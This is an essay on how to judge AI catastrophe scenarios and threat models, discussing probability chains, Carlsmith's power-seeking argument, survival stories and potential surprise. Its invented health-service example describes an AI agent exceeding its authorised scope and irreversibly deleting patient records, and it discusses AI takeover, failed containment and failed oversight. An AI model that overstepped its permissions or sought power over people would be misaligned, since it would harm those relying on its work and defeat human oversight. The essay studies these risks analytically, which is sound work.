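# How to judge AI catastrophe scenarios and threat models: by truth, by what they do for planners, or as imagined models

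## What threat models and catastrophe scenarios are, and what they claim

A catastrophe scenario describes one way a very large harm could come about. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. Military strategists, oil companies, climate researchers and software engineers have all used one or the other, and people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now use both. Most of the harms they write about have not happened, so nobody can check these scenarios and threat models against past cases, and people disagree about what makes one better than another. Some judge them by whether they are true, or at least probable. Others judge them by what they do for the planners who use them. A third group treats them as imagined models, of the kind that physicists and economists use to study real systems.

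### Scenario, forecast, threat model, target system

Scholars of scenario planning have long complained that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, tested the complaint by collecting 77 definitions and counting the words in them. "Future" came up 85 times, followed by "description" (28), "possible" (26), "plausible" (19) and "story" (18). They used these counts to build a fairly specific composite definition. In it, a scenario is a possible and plausible story or description set in the future, about outside forces that its users do not control, and it belongs to a set of alternatives that differ in some important way. No word for probability appears among the 26 most common terms, but this is limited evidence because most of the definitions came from one school of planners who prefer plausibility to probability. Climate researchers use the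 word in a similar way. The preface to a workshop report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, IPCC (2023), describes scenarios as plausible, internally consistent and "neither predictions nor forecasts". A scenario is therefore a description of one way the future could unfold, usually one of several and usually given without a probability. In a short, made-up example about AI, four shipping companies let AI agents negotiate their freight contracts in 2029, the agents settle on the same high prices, and by autumn three ports are short of grain.

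A forecast states that something will happen, often with a probability or a date, whereas a projection states what follows from chosen assumptions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a forecast in 2022 when he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%, a figure cited in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini. A scenario also needs a story about how the world reaches an outcome, so two forecasts side by side are not a pair of scenarios. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) gives the example of an oil price that may be 20 or 40 dollars a barrel in 2010, which is only one quantity under two assumptions. Readers still confuse scenarios with forecasts. The IPCC published six scenarios in 1992 and explicitly advised using the full range, yet researchers often took a single high-emission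 scenario as their baseline, according to *Scenarios* (2022), a Cambridge University Press chapter on the panel's work.

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of, say, an application or a computer system. Writers on AI risk have borrowed the term and use it more loosely, and in their threat models the attacker may be the AI system itself.

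Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a threat model of this kind. They follow one pathway. People create a "seed AI" that can improve itself; it does so again and again; the result is a system far more intelligent than any human; that system gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. They then draw the pathway as a fault tree, a diagram with which engineers show what combinations of events produce a failure. Six conditions have to hold together:

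- superintelligence by this route is possible;
- somebody builds the seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the system's goals safe fail;
- the system does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum attach no probabilities to these conditions. Each is either true or false, and if any one is false, this pathway does not lead to catastrophe. They describe fault trees as a way to model whole sets of related scenarios. This is also how threat models differ from scenarios, since a threat model leaves out the particular actors and events of each scenario and keeps only the steps that the related scenarios have in common.

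Threat models and catastrophe scenarios both have a target system, the part of the world that people use them to learn about. The four shipping companies above are fictional, but the target system of their story is the real freight market, including any firms that let software set their prices. Sometimes the target does not exist yet either. Barrett and Baum noted that there was no superintelligence for their model to describe, only a proposal that somebody might one day build one.

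### Where the practices came from

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, studied nuclear war by writing scenarios, hypothetical sequences of events that led by different routes to war with the Soviet Union. The word came from Hollywood; by one account that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett 2014), Kahn used scenarios to convince the US Air Force that different sequences could have very different outcomes. He did not use probabilities in this work. A parallel French school, around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel, was more interested in what ought to happen. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell started its own long-term studies in 1965, and its planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland knew both traditions. According to *Living in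 the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers 2013), they avoided both probabilities and ideals, and asked first of all that a scenario be plausible. Climate researchers used scenarios as inputs for climate models. An IPCC expert group drew up four emissions scenarios for this purpose in 1989, and by 2000 there were forty. The present framework is a grid of five storylines about society and seven levels of extra heat trapped in the atmosphere.

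Threat modelling developed among software engineers. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, dates Microsoft's first written method to an internal paper of 1999, though people there had modelled threats before that. Shostack, in *20 Years of STRIDE*, names the paper's writers as Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg and adds that it was not public for more than a decade. Fear of intelligent machines is far older than threat modelling. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces it from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Irving J. Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom popularised a thought experiment that is already a small scenario: a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips leaves a world with many paperclips and no people. Planners' and engineers' methods were applied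 to AI later. Barrett and Baum borrowed fault trees from studies of nuclear power plants, homeland security and nuclear war, and other writers have produced long narratives with specific dates, such as *AI 2027*.

### An invented example

It helps to have one case simple enough to take apart. The following is invented, numbers included. A national health service gives an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks of many steps on computer systems by itself, the job of cutting the cost of storing patient records. The threat model has four steps:

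1. The agent is able to act outside its authorised scope.
2. It does so in pursuit of its task.
3. Nobody notices in time.
4. The agent's action causes harm that nobody can undo.

In one scenario that fits these steps, the agent is supposed to remove duplicate files, but an administrator has also given it permission to change the main archive. Deleting old records saves far more money than deleting duplicates, and the agent deletes the old records. The health service keeps its backups for thirty days, so "in time" here means within thirty days. On day forty a doctor asks for a scan from 2019, and by then the last copies of several million records are gone. The scenario does not require the agent to want to hurt anybody, or to want anything at all.

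Other scenarios fit the same four steps. Suppose step 1 can happen in two ways (the agent is given too broad a permission, or it finds a password in a shared folder) and step 3 in three (nobody reads the logs, the logs leave out deletions, or the alarm goes to someone on leave). The threat model then covers six possible sequences of events, and a scenario describes one of them.

### Six claims in one text

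An author who publishes the health-service story might be asserting any of six things, and readers often cannot tell which.

| Claim | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| This could happen | An agent could destroy the archive. |
| It would happen by this mechanism | If an agent does destroy the archive, it will be through excess access and slow detection. |
| If X, then Y | If an agent deletes the records and nobody restores them within thirty days, they are gone for good. |
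| It has this probability or date | There is a 2% chance of such a loss before 2030. |
| These are all the ways it could happen | An agent has no other route to destroying the archive. |
| We would be ready for it | Staff who have worked through the story would catch the deletion in time. |

The first claim is the most modest. Bales and colleagues advise readers to take the arguments they review as aiming at "plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". Carlsmith's 10% estimate belongs in the fourth row. Readers can accept the first claim without agreeing to any figure, so showing that 10% is too high does not weaken that claim.

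Part of a claim about mechanism can be wrong while the rest holds. In their review, Bales and colleagues divide the worry about power-seeking AI into four questions: why a system would seek power, why it would succeed, why that would end in catastrophe, and why people would deploy such a system. They give three separate answers to the second question. The system might be far more capable than humans, very many copies of it might work together, or people might hand over power because the systems are useful. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be far more capable than humans therefore rejects only the first of these mechanisms and still has to address the other two.

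A conditional claim can be true even if its condition is never met. The third row of the table follows from the backup schedule alone, whether or not any agent ever misbehaves. Climate scenarios work largely in this way. Researchers assume a path of emissions and calculate the warming that goes with it. The calculation isn't wrong just because the world will probably follow some other path, although that may be a good reason not to base spending on it.

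Readers are especially apt to assume that a threat model is complete, even when it doesn't claim to be. Barrett and Baum's six conditions are all necessary for a catastrophe by the pathway they chose, but they mention that other AI scenarios may also cause great harm. Kasirzadeh describes one by contrasting a "decisive" catastrophe, an abrupt event of the kind in the fault tree, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions from AI weaken markets, institutions and public trust until a modest shock causes a collapse. The accumulative kind doesn't require a seed AI, so a government that took the fault tree for a full list of dangers would be watching for the wrong signs. *The Use of Scenarios*, from Kahn's own think tank, the Hudson Institute, concedes that scenarios "may do little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on".

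The sixth claim is about the readers, and it can be true even where a forecast would have failed. According to an introductory note to Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, Shell's managers were prepared for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. This is friendly testimony, since Wack had run the planning division involved, but the claim is clear and does not depend on a date.

The word "risk" makes this harder to sort out because it has several meanings. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four: an unwanted event that may occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. In her example of the fourth, a 1% chance of wrong medical advice and an average liability of $500,000 give a risk of $5,000 per consultation. "Agents pose a risk to patient records" could use the word in any of the four senses.

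### Three standards

Under the truth standard, a scenario or threat model is good to the extent that its claims are true, probable or supported by evidence. Someone applying it to the health-service example would check each step separately, by auditing how many agents have more access than their task needs, running agents on a copy of the archive and counting the wrongful deletions, and finding out how long hospitals usually take to notice missing files. The standard ranges from plausibility, at the weaker end, to a numerical probability. Plausibility is a qualitative judgement that something could happen, and it rests on the strength of the supporting knowledge.

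By the planning standard, a scenario is good if it improves planners' abilities and their mental models, which are their working pictures of how a situation fits together. Wack wrote that scenarios help when they "change the decision makers' assumptions about how the world works". He also required a sound analysis of reality, so a vivid story was not enough. Threat modelling can serve a similar purpose. Among its goals at Microsoft, Shostack lists training people to analyse security even when they are not doing a formal exercise. The health-service story would meet this standard if administrators who had discussed it went on to check permissions and read the logs more often than before, whether or not an agent ever deletes an archive.

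The model standard treats a scenario as an imagined system from which people can learn something about a real one. A physicist works out how a pendulum would swing without friction, knowing that no such pendulum exists, and learns something about clocks. A reader who takes the health-service story this way first has to work out whether, within the story, a deletion on day one must be permanent by day forty if there are thirty days of backups and no one reads the logs. The reader then has to judge how much of the answer applies to real archives, where backup schedules differ and several people may be checking the logs. Kahn's scenarios suit this reading. Millett compares them to imaginary war games, and the Hudson Institute recommended scenarios as artificial "case histories" for subjects with too few actual cases to study.

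## Judging a scenario by its probability

The truth standard is most demanding when it requires a numerical probability for a scenario. To get one, an analyst breaks the scenario into steps, estimates how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the estimates. Philosophers have used this method to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and much of the argument about their estimates is about the method itself.

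### Multiplying the steps

The health-service example already has four steps, so it only needs numbers, which are invented like the rest of it. They describe what happens by 2030 at 1,000 health services that each give an agent the job of cutting storage costs.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Health services left |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is able to act outside its authorised scope | 0.5 | 500 |
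| It does so in pursuit of its task | 0.4 | 200 |
| Nobody notices in time | 0.3 | 60 |
| The action causes harm that nobody can undo | 0.2 | 12 |

The product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012, so 1.2% of the health services lose records for good. With the letters A to D for the four steps, the rule is:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

It is easy to overlook the condition attached to a probability. The 0.3 in the table is the share of services that would overlook a mass deletion among the 200 where an agent had too much access and used it. Nobody is likely to be monitoring permissions or logs at those services, so the share is higher there than among all health services, where it is perhaps one in ten. An analyst who used 0.1 instead would get 0.4%, a third of the right answer.

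Suppose the storyteller adds a fifth step, in which a doctor asks for one of the lost scans, and gives that step a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole story is then 0.012 × 0.9 = 0.0108, or about 11 health services in 1,000, all of which were already among the 12. Even a nearly certain detail lowers the probability slightly, and no detail can raise it, because every case that fits the longer story also fits the shorter one.

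### The conjunction fallacy

Readers often think a scenario is more probable when it has more detail. But a conjunction, the claim that two or more things are all true, can never be more probable than any one of them. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called judgements that break this rule the "conjunction fallacy". They described a fictional woman, Linda, as outspoken, very bright and concerned about social justice. The great majority of respondents ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", because the feminism fitted the description and they mistook that fit for probability. Almost nobody made the mistake when the description gave only Linda's age and sex.

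In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also tried this on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, who estimated the chances of events in 1983. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another judged the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion, more than three times as much. It was 0.22% for a 30% drop in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same drop with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Among 245 Canadian students, the estimate was 2.2% for a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people and 3.1% for one that followed a Californian earthquake. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that once a story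 offers a cause, people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and this higher probability raises their estimate for the pair.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman reply that people outside the laboratory also seldom see a detailed story alongside the bare outcome. In one experiment, students could win $25 by betting on a sequence of die rolls. One sequence was another with an extra roll in front, so it could never come up without the shorter one, yet 65% of those who played for real money chose the longer one. That is hard to explain by supposing that respondents took "probable" to mean something like "informative". But Tversky and Kahneman built their problems to bring out the error, and they say that its frequency in their studies doesn't measure how common it is in everyday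 judgement.

The wording of a question makes a large difference. Students estimated the percentage of men in a survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of students made it higher. That share fell to 25% when students estimated how many of 100 men fit each description, and to 11% when they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. This is a good reason to picture 1,000 health services before writing down a probability of 1.2%.

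Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main tool for assessing probabilities. One reason is the conjunction fallacy. The other is that a scenario draws attention to outcomes that come about through a sequence of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, and away from outcomes that can happen in many individually unlikely ways, such as its failure. Someone who reads a single vivid catastrophe story may therefore overestimate the probability of that story while underestimating the overall probability of catastrophe.

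### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied the multiplication to AI systems that seek power over people. His argument has six premises. They concern the period up to 2070, and each one after the first is conditional on those before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would bring them.
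2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
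6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5%, and in a note of May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Both figures predate ChatGPT and are one philosopher's judgments at the time. He called the first "highly-unstable", as any such figure would be, because small changes to each premise compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If all six premises had the same probability, raising it from 61% to 68% would roughly double the result, from about 5% to about 10%.

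Carlsmith hoped above all to lay out the arguments so that people could debate them productively, and the number was secondary. A chain of premises helps because someone who thinks the total should be 0.1% has to say which premise's probability is too high. The dispute is then about a specific question, such as how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power.

### Does a long chain push the answer down?

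The doctor's request added a step, which narrowed the event and lowered its probability. Splitting a step describes the same event in smaller pieces, so the probability stays the same. For example, the 0.2 probability of harm that nobody can undo might be split into a 0.5 probability that the backups have expired and a 0.4 probability that, if they have, no other hospital holds copies. The product is still 0.2. If an analyst correctly splits a four-step chain into twenty steps, the longer chain has the same probability as the original.

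People may not split a scenario into steps correctly. They may hesitate to write 0.98 even where it is the right figure, or forget to raise the probabilities of later steps in light of the earlier ones, and each mistake lowers the product a little. Carlsmith wrote an appendix to guard against some of the problems with multi-step arguments. The same issue came up on the forum LessWrong, where the post *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* argues that even someone who gives a 90% chance to things going wrong at each of five stages should expect them all to go wrong only 59% of the time. A commenter objected that mistakes in the five predictions would be correlated, so they shouldn't be multiplied as if they were independent.

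The commenter has a point, and an example shows how much it matters. Suppose a pessimist thinks two pictures of the world are equally likely. In the first, every stage is certain to go wrong. In the second, each stage has an 80% chance of going wrong. Her probability that any single stage goes wrong is 90%, and her probability that all five do is the average of 100% and 33%, or about 66%. Each stage that goes wrong is evidence for the first picture, so her estimate for each later stage, given that the earlier ones went wrong, should be above 90%.

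Experiments don't settle which way people err overall. Earlier studies cited by Tversky and Kahneman found that people's direct estimates of a combined event generally exceed the product of their estimates for its parts. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that people overestimate the combined event, but a critic of long chains could argue that people underestimate the parts instead. Any such bias would lower the estimate for whatever outcome the analyst puts at the end of the chain. If someone lists ten things that must all go right for humanity to survive and gives each a 90% chance, the estimated chance of survival is only about 35%.

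### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper that first came out in the journal *Philosophy of AI* in 2025, start from the other end. They ask how humanity might survive AI, and propose four kinds of "survival story":

- technical plateau, in which scientific barriers keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful;
- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make them so;
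- alignment, in which extremely powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying humanity;
- oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They picture these as layers of Swiss cheese, a common image in accident research, in which an accident happens only if it finds a hole in every layer. Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. To estimate P(doom), the informal name for the probability of such an end, a reader takes the chance that there is no technical plateau, multiplies it by the chance that there is no ban given that, and goes on in the same way through alignment and oversight. Cappelen and colleagues try this for several imaginary readers:

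| Reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

The four middle columns give the chance that a story succeeds if those before it have failed. The strong optimist thinks each story nine times as likely as the pessimist does, and the pessimist's P(doom) comes out 6,561 times as high as the optimist's. So the method magnifies disagreement. (It also invites slips. For a reader who gives each story between 5% and 25%, the paper prints a range of 24% to 81%, but four layers at 25% give 32%.)

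From this Cappelen and colleagues conclude that P(doom) is significant, at least 5% or so, because a lower figure requires a lot of confidence. A reader who is 80% sure that at least one of the plateaus will happen must still give a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will work to bring P(doom) down to 5%. They think such confidence is hard to justify, because a ban would need the whole world to agree and because small failures of oversight add up over a long time. The arithmetic shows what an optimist has to believe, but whether those beliefs are unreasonable depends entirely on the arguments against each story.

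### Ways to survive that are not on the list

The calculation only works if the four stories cover every way to survive. Leonard Dung, a philosopher who wrote a commentary on the paper, doubts that they do. He describes a "multipolar" world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them hostile to human goals and beyond anybody's control. Humanity survives because the others would block any system that tried to take over. There is no plateau, the systems are not aligned, and nobody is overseeing them in any normal sense. Cappelen and colleagues had mentioned such a case and classed it as an extreme form of oversight. Dung answers that the label makes no difference, because if a reader wasn't thinking of rival AI systems when she wrote 0.5 for oversight, her figure leaves them out and her P(doom) is too high.

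The original paper suggests fixing this by adding a fifth layer called "other survival stories". Dung objects that nobody can estimate the probability of a set of scenarios without knowing what is in it. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with numbers. If the extra layer is given a 50% chance, the moderate optimist's 6.25% falls to about 3.1%. If the layer later turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the figure falls to 0.39% instead. Nothing the reader knows at the start favours either figure.

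Dung proposes using both methods. An argument such as Carlsmith's follows one route to doom and leaves out others, so it gives a lower bound on the probability of doom. Survival stories leave out ways of being saved, so they give an upper bound, and the true probability should lie between the two. This is sensible, but the bounds hold only if the estimates behind them are right. If Carlsmith's figure for one premise is far too high, his total may be above the true probability.

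In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept multipolarity as a fifth survival story and agree that their model gives an upper bound "in principle", but they doubt that the true probability is much lower. They compare their list of stories to a list of reasons why a friend might miss a party, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list is incomplete, but they would find it strange if he stayed away for a reason that isn't on it. The comparison is weak because we know the usual reasons from seeing many people miss parties, and nobody has seen even one civilisation survive the arrival of superhuman AI. Their concession also matters more than they allow, because adding a fifth story at 50% lowers the moderate optimist's probability of catastrophe to 3.1%, below the 5% that they had called a conservative result.

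An incomplete list can also make P(doom) too low. Kate Vredenburgh, another commentator, draws on Kasirzadeh's idea of a slow, accumulative catastrophe, which modest AI systems could cause if enough organisations relied on them. A technical plateau would then count as a success in the model while the danger kept growing. The reply is that systems able to cause extinction over hundreds of years are too powerful to count as a technical plateau. This preserves the upper bound by narrowing the meaning of "technical plateau". A reader who gave a plateau a probability of 0.5 because she expects AI to stay at a modest level now has to lower that number.

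### Layers that depend on each other

Grossi's other objections concern the layers that are on the list. He doesn't dispute the formula, which already makes each layer conditional on the failure of the earlier ones. He objects to readers assigning 50% to every layer because they have no idea about any of them. Some oversight methods use AI to watch AI, and these work only if the watching systems are aligned, so they are unavailable once alignment has failed. If they make up half of the ways oversight might succeed, its chance of success is 25% instead of 50%, and P(doom) rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi then adds methods that depend on a successful ban, which by this stage has also failed. If the AI-based methods, the ban-dependent methods and the remaining methods each make up a third, oversight's chance of success drops to about 17% and P(doom) rises to 10.4%.

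He admits that this relies on a controversial principle, that someone with no information should treat the options as equally likely. The results depend on how one divides the options. Someone who sorted oversight into four kinds, only one of which needed aligned AI, would get 7.8%. So it would be a mistake to treat 10.4% as a better estimate than 6.25%. The exercise does show that assigning 50% to each layer is not a neutral starting point, because the layers share causes and a reader has to think about each connection. The published replies to critics address Dung and Vredenburgh but not Grossi.

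Grossi also thinks that such estimates confuse risk with uncertainty. In this distinction, which goes back to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, risk means that the odds are known, as with dice, and uncertainty means that they are unknown or undefined. The unlisted survival stories are one source of uncertainty. Another is that nobody knows how trying to use one layer will affect the others. Suppose an AI accident leads to a ban, which ends funding and stops research on controlling AI systems. If a powerful system appears some years later anyway, the failed ban will have made oversight less likely to work. A column with one number per layer can't show this effect. An analyst could work out separate columns for worlds with and without an attempted ban, but she would still be guessing at the odds in each. The economist G. L. S. Shackle would have replaced probabilities here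 with potential surprise, a measure of how surprised one would be if the event happened.

### One path and the total

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of destroying a health service's records by any route, and the four-step path accounts for 1.2 percentage points of that. The other 0.8 might come from agents that destroy the records without ever leaving their authorised scope, for instance by following an administrator's bad rule about which files to keep. If an expert proved the four-step path impossible, the total would fall to 0.8%, not to zero.

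With catastrophes on a larger scale, nobody knows how much of the total a given path makes up. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds two paths together. Both begin with the arrival of transformative AI (probability p₁) followed by an AI takeover (p₂). After that, either the AI is badly aligned (p₃), or it is well aligned but nobody can correct it (p₄):

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With invented values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first path gives 12% and the second 5.6%, for a total of 17.6%. The factor (1 − p₃) prevents any future from being counted in both paths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also includes a term for permanent losses that happen without the catastrophe under study, such as a gradual loss of human power. That term is limited only by the probability remaining after the other terms.

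A scenario can therefore be very improbable while the kind of event it describes is not. Twenty mutually exclusive routes to the same kind of event, each with a probability of 0.5%, have a combined probability of 10%, but someone who read about them one at a time could dismiss every one as far-fetched. Authors also can't show how many other routes there are by describing one at length, however convincing the description is.

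### Why nobody can grade the result

If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 1,000 days, we can check the forecasts by seeing whether it rained on about 100 of them. There is no such record of outcomes for checking forecasts of the end of human civilisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that estimates of P(doom) have no past cases to draw on and no standard method, and that people mean different things by "doom".

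Waiting for the outcome is of limited help in judging a catastrophe forecast. A common way to score a probability is to square its difference from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If there is no catastrophe by 2070, a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 and a forecast of zero scores 0, even if 5% was the better judgement on the evidence. If there is a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that many of his readers could expect to see his claims confirmed or falsified. That may work for some premises, since people will find out whether anyone builds the kind of systems he describes. Early steps with dates, like those in *AI 2027*, are easier still to grade. But a good record on those steps is weak evidence about the last ones, which concern a situation no forecaster has been in.

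Readers can check probability estimates against one another without waiting to see what happens. Tversky and Kahneman note that, outside random sampling, probability theory doesn't determine the probability of an uncertain event and only constrains how different probabilities fit together. Dung uses this as a test. If someone's lower bound for doom is above their upper bound, at least one of the two is wrong. A reader who accepts both Carlsmith's revised figure and the moderate optimist's column has a lower bound of more than 10% by 2070 and an upper bound of 6.25% over a few thousand years, the period Cappelen and colleagues have in mind. She has to change at least one of them unless the two figures are about different events, which to some extent they are. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, but leave out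 a future in which AI systems hold political power and let people live much as they like. Carlsmith's fifth premise, the permanent disempowerment of practically everyone, could well include that future.

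## Judging a threat model by plausibility and by evidence for its steps

Planners who can't defend a probability often call a scenario plausible instead. People use the word loosely, but there have been at least two serious attempts to define it precisely. One is Shackle's potential surprise, which measures disbelief rather than belief. Researchers who study loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, have instead graded the evidence for each part of the threat model.

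### Potential surprise

Shackle developed his measure in the 1940s and 1950s, mainly for business decisions. Derbyshire applies it to scenarios in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* and gives two reasons why Shackle rejected probability. One is that some decisions happen only once. An oil company that cuts its refining capacity can't repeat the decision a hundred times to see how often it works out, and the cut itself changes the market.

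A defender of probability can answer that a number may express one person's confidence about a single event, but Shackle's other reason applies to such numbers too. Suppose investigators think the loss of an archive has three possible causes, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If somebody thinks of a fourth cause, the investigators can give it a probability only by lowering the others, because the total must be 1, even though they have learned nothing new about the first three.

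The usual remedy is a catch-all category for whatever nobody has thought of. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, finds it in a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, who imagined a critic complaining that every list of scenarios is incomplete. But nobody knows what probability to give the catch-all, a difficulty Dung raised about "other survival stories". People also tend to set this probability too low. For example, someone asked for the chance of being late tomorrow may give a lower figure than the sum of her figures for oversleeping, heavy traffic and meeting a friend on the way.

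Shackle asks how surprised you would be if an outcome occurred while you still saw the world as you do now. Zero means the outcome seems perfectly possible, and the top of the scale, say 10, means you wholly disbelieve in it. These degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total, so an investigator can give zero to three causes and later to a fourth without changing the others. She can also give the catch-all a degree and revise it separately.

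For each option, Shackle's decision-maker picks the one gain and the one loss that draw her attention most, given their size and how surprising they would be. She then compares these pairs to choose between options, rather than averaging over all the outcomes. In Derbyshire's example, an entrepreneur considering a $5,000 investment focuses on a loss of $10,000, with a surprise of about 3, and a gain of $25,000, with a surprise of about 4. Derbyshire suggests that this attention to extremes might have led the British government to order a strict quarantine immediately in early 2020, instead of spending two weeks on modelling. That is speculative, since ministers could have focused just as easily on the worst economic outcome of a quarantine.

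Shackle wrote to Shell's chief economist that there was an "essential unity" between his ideas and the company's scenarios. Derbyshire reports that Shell's planners in the 1970s left out probabilities because participants lost interest in futures they thought improbable, including some that could have been very damaging.

### The rules for "or" and "and"

Suppose an archive could be lost in two ways, one with a surprise of 2 and the other with a surprise of 7. Losing it in one way or the other then has a surprise of 2, because the less surprising way is enough. The philosopher Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, writes the rule as a minimum:

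surprise(A or B) = the smaller of surprise(A) and surprise(B)

One of Shackle's own postulates, which Derbyshire reprints, amounts to the same thing. A hypothesis has the same degree of surprise as the least surprising way it could turn out true.

A threat model also needs a rule for "and", and Shackle never settled on one. According to Spohn, he published one version in 1949, repeated it in 1961 and then tried several others. But the "or" rule already sets a lower limit on how surprising a story is. "Nobody notices in time" can come true as part of the whole health-service story or in some other way. It is only as surprising as the less surprising of these, so it can't be more surprising than the whole story. The same is true of every step, so a story is at least as surprising as its most surprising step.

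Here are the four steps again with invented degrees:

| Step | Surprise, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| The agent is able to act outside its authorised scope | 1 |
| It does so in pursuit of its task | 2 |
| Nobody notices in time | 3 |
| The action causes harm that nobody can undo | 6 |

The simplest "and" rule takes the largest of these degrees, so the whole story has a surprise of 6. As with multiplication, the analyst has to judge each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. Otherwise, the rule would absurdly imply that a coin landing both heads and tails on one toss is unsurprising, because neither result is surprising by itself.

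In the fifth step, a doctor asks for one of the lost scans. With several million records gone, it would be more surprising if no doctor ever asked for one. The four-step story can continue with or without such a request, and the version with it is less surprising, so by the "or" rule that version has the same surprise as the four-step story. This holds whichever "and" rule we use. Under multiplication, the same step lowered the probability from 1.2% to 1.08%.

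This may appeal to anyone who worries that long chains push estimates down, but it gives a threat model with ten mildly surprising steps the same degree of surprise as a threat model with one such step. Similarly, heads on a single toss of a fair coin has a surprise of zero, so by the simplest rule ten heads in a row also has a surprise of zero. Yet the probability of that run is about 0.1%, and most people who saw it would suspect the coin was biased.

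Potential surprise doesn't accumulate across alternatives either. Twenty improbable routes to a catastrophe can add up to a substantial probability, but if each route has a potential surprise of 6, so does the catastrophe. An analyst who uses only potential surprise therefore can't treat a danger as worse because it can come about in many ways.

Derbyshire argues that the conjunction fallacy supports Shackle. Extra details make a story seem more plausible to people while making it less probable, he says, so plausibility must guide their decisions. But the people who ranked Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller also broke Shackle's rule. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so "bank teller" can't be the more surprising of the two. If plausibility is what extra detail increases, then potential surprise doesn't measure it.

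### Is plausibility more than an unstated probability?

Planners who call a scenario plausible may have a rough probability in mind that they would rather not write down. L. J. Savage's theory of subjective probability, set out in the 1950s, supports this suspicion because it gives a way to infer people's probabilities from their choices. Suppose a health service can afford to guard its archive against agents or floods but not both, and the two would do equal damage and cost the same to protect against. If it chooses to guard against agents, it apparently thinks they are the more likely danger. It had to compare the two dangers even if it called both plausible.

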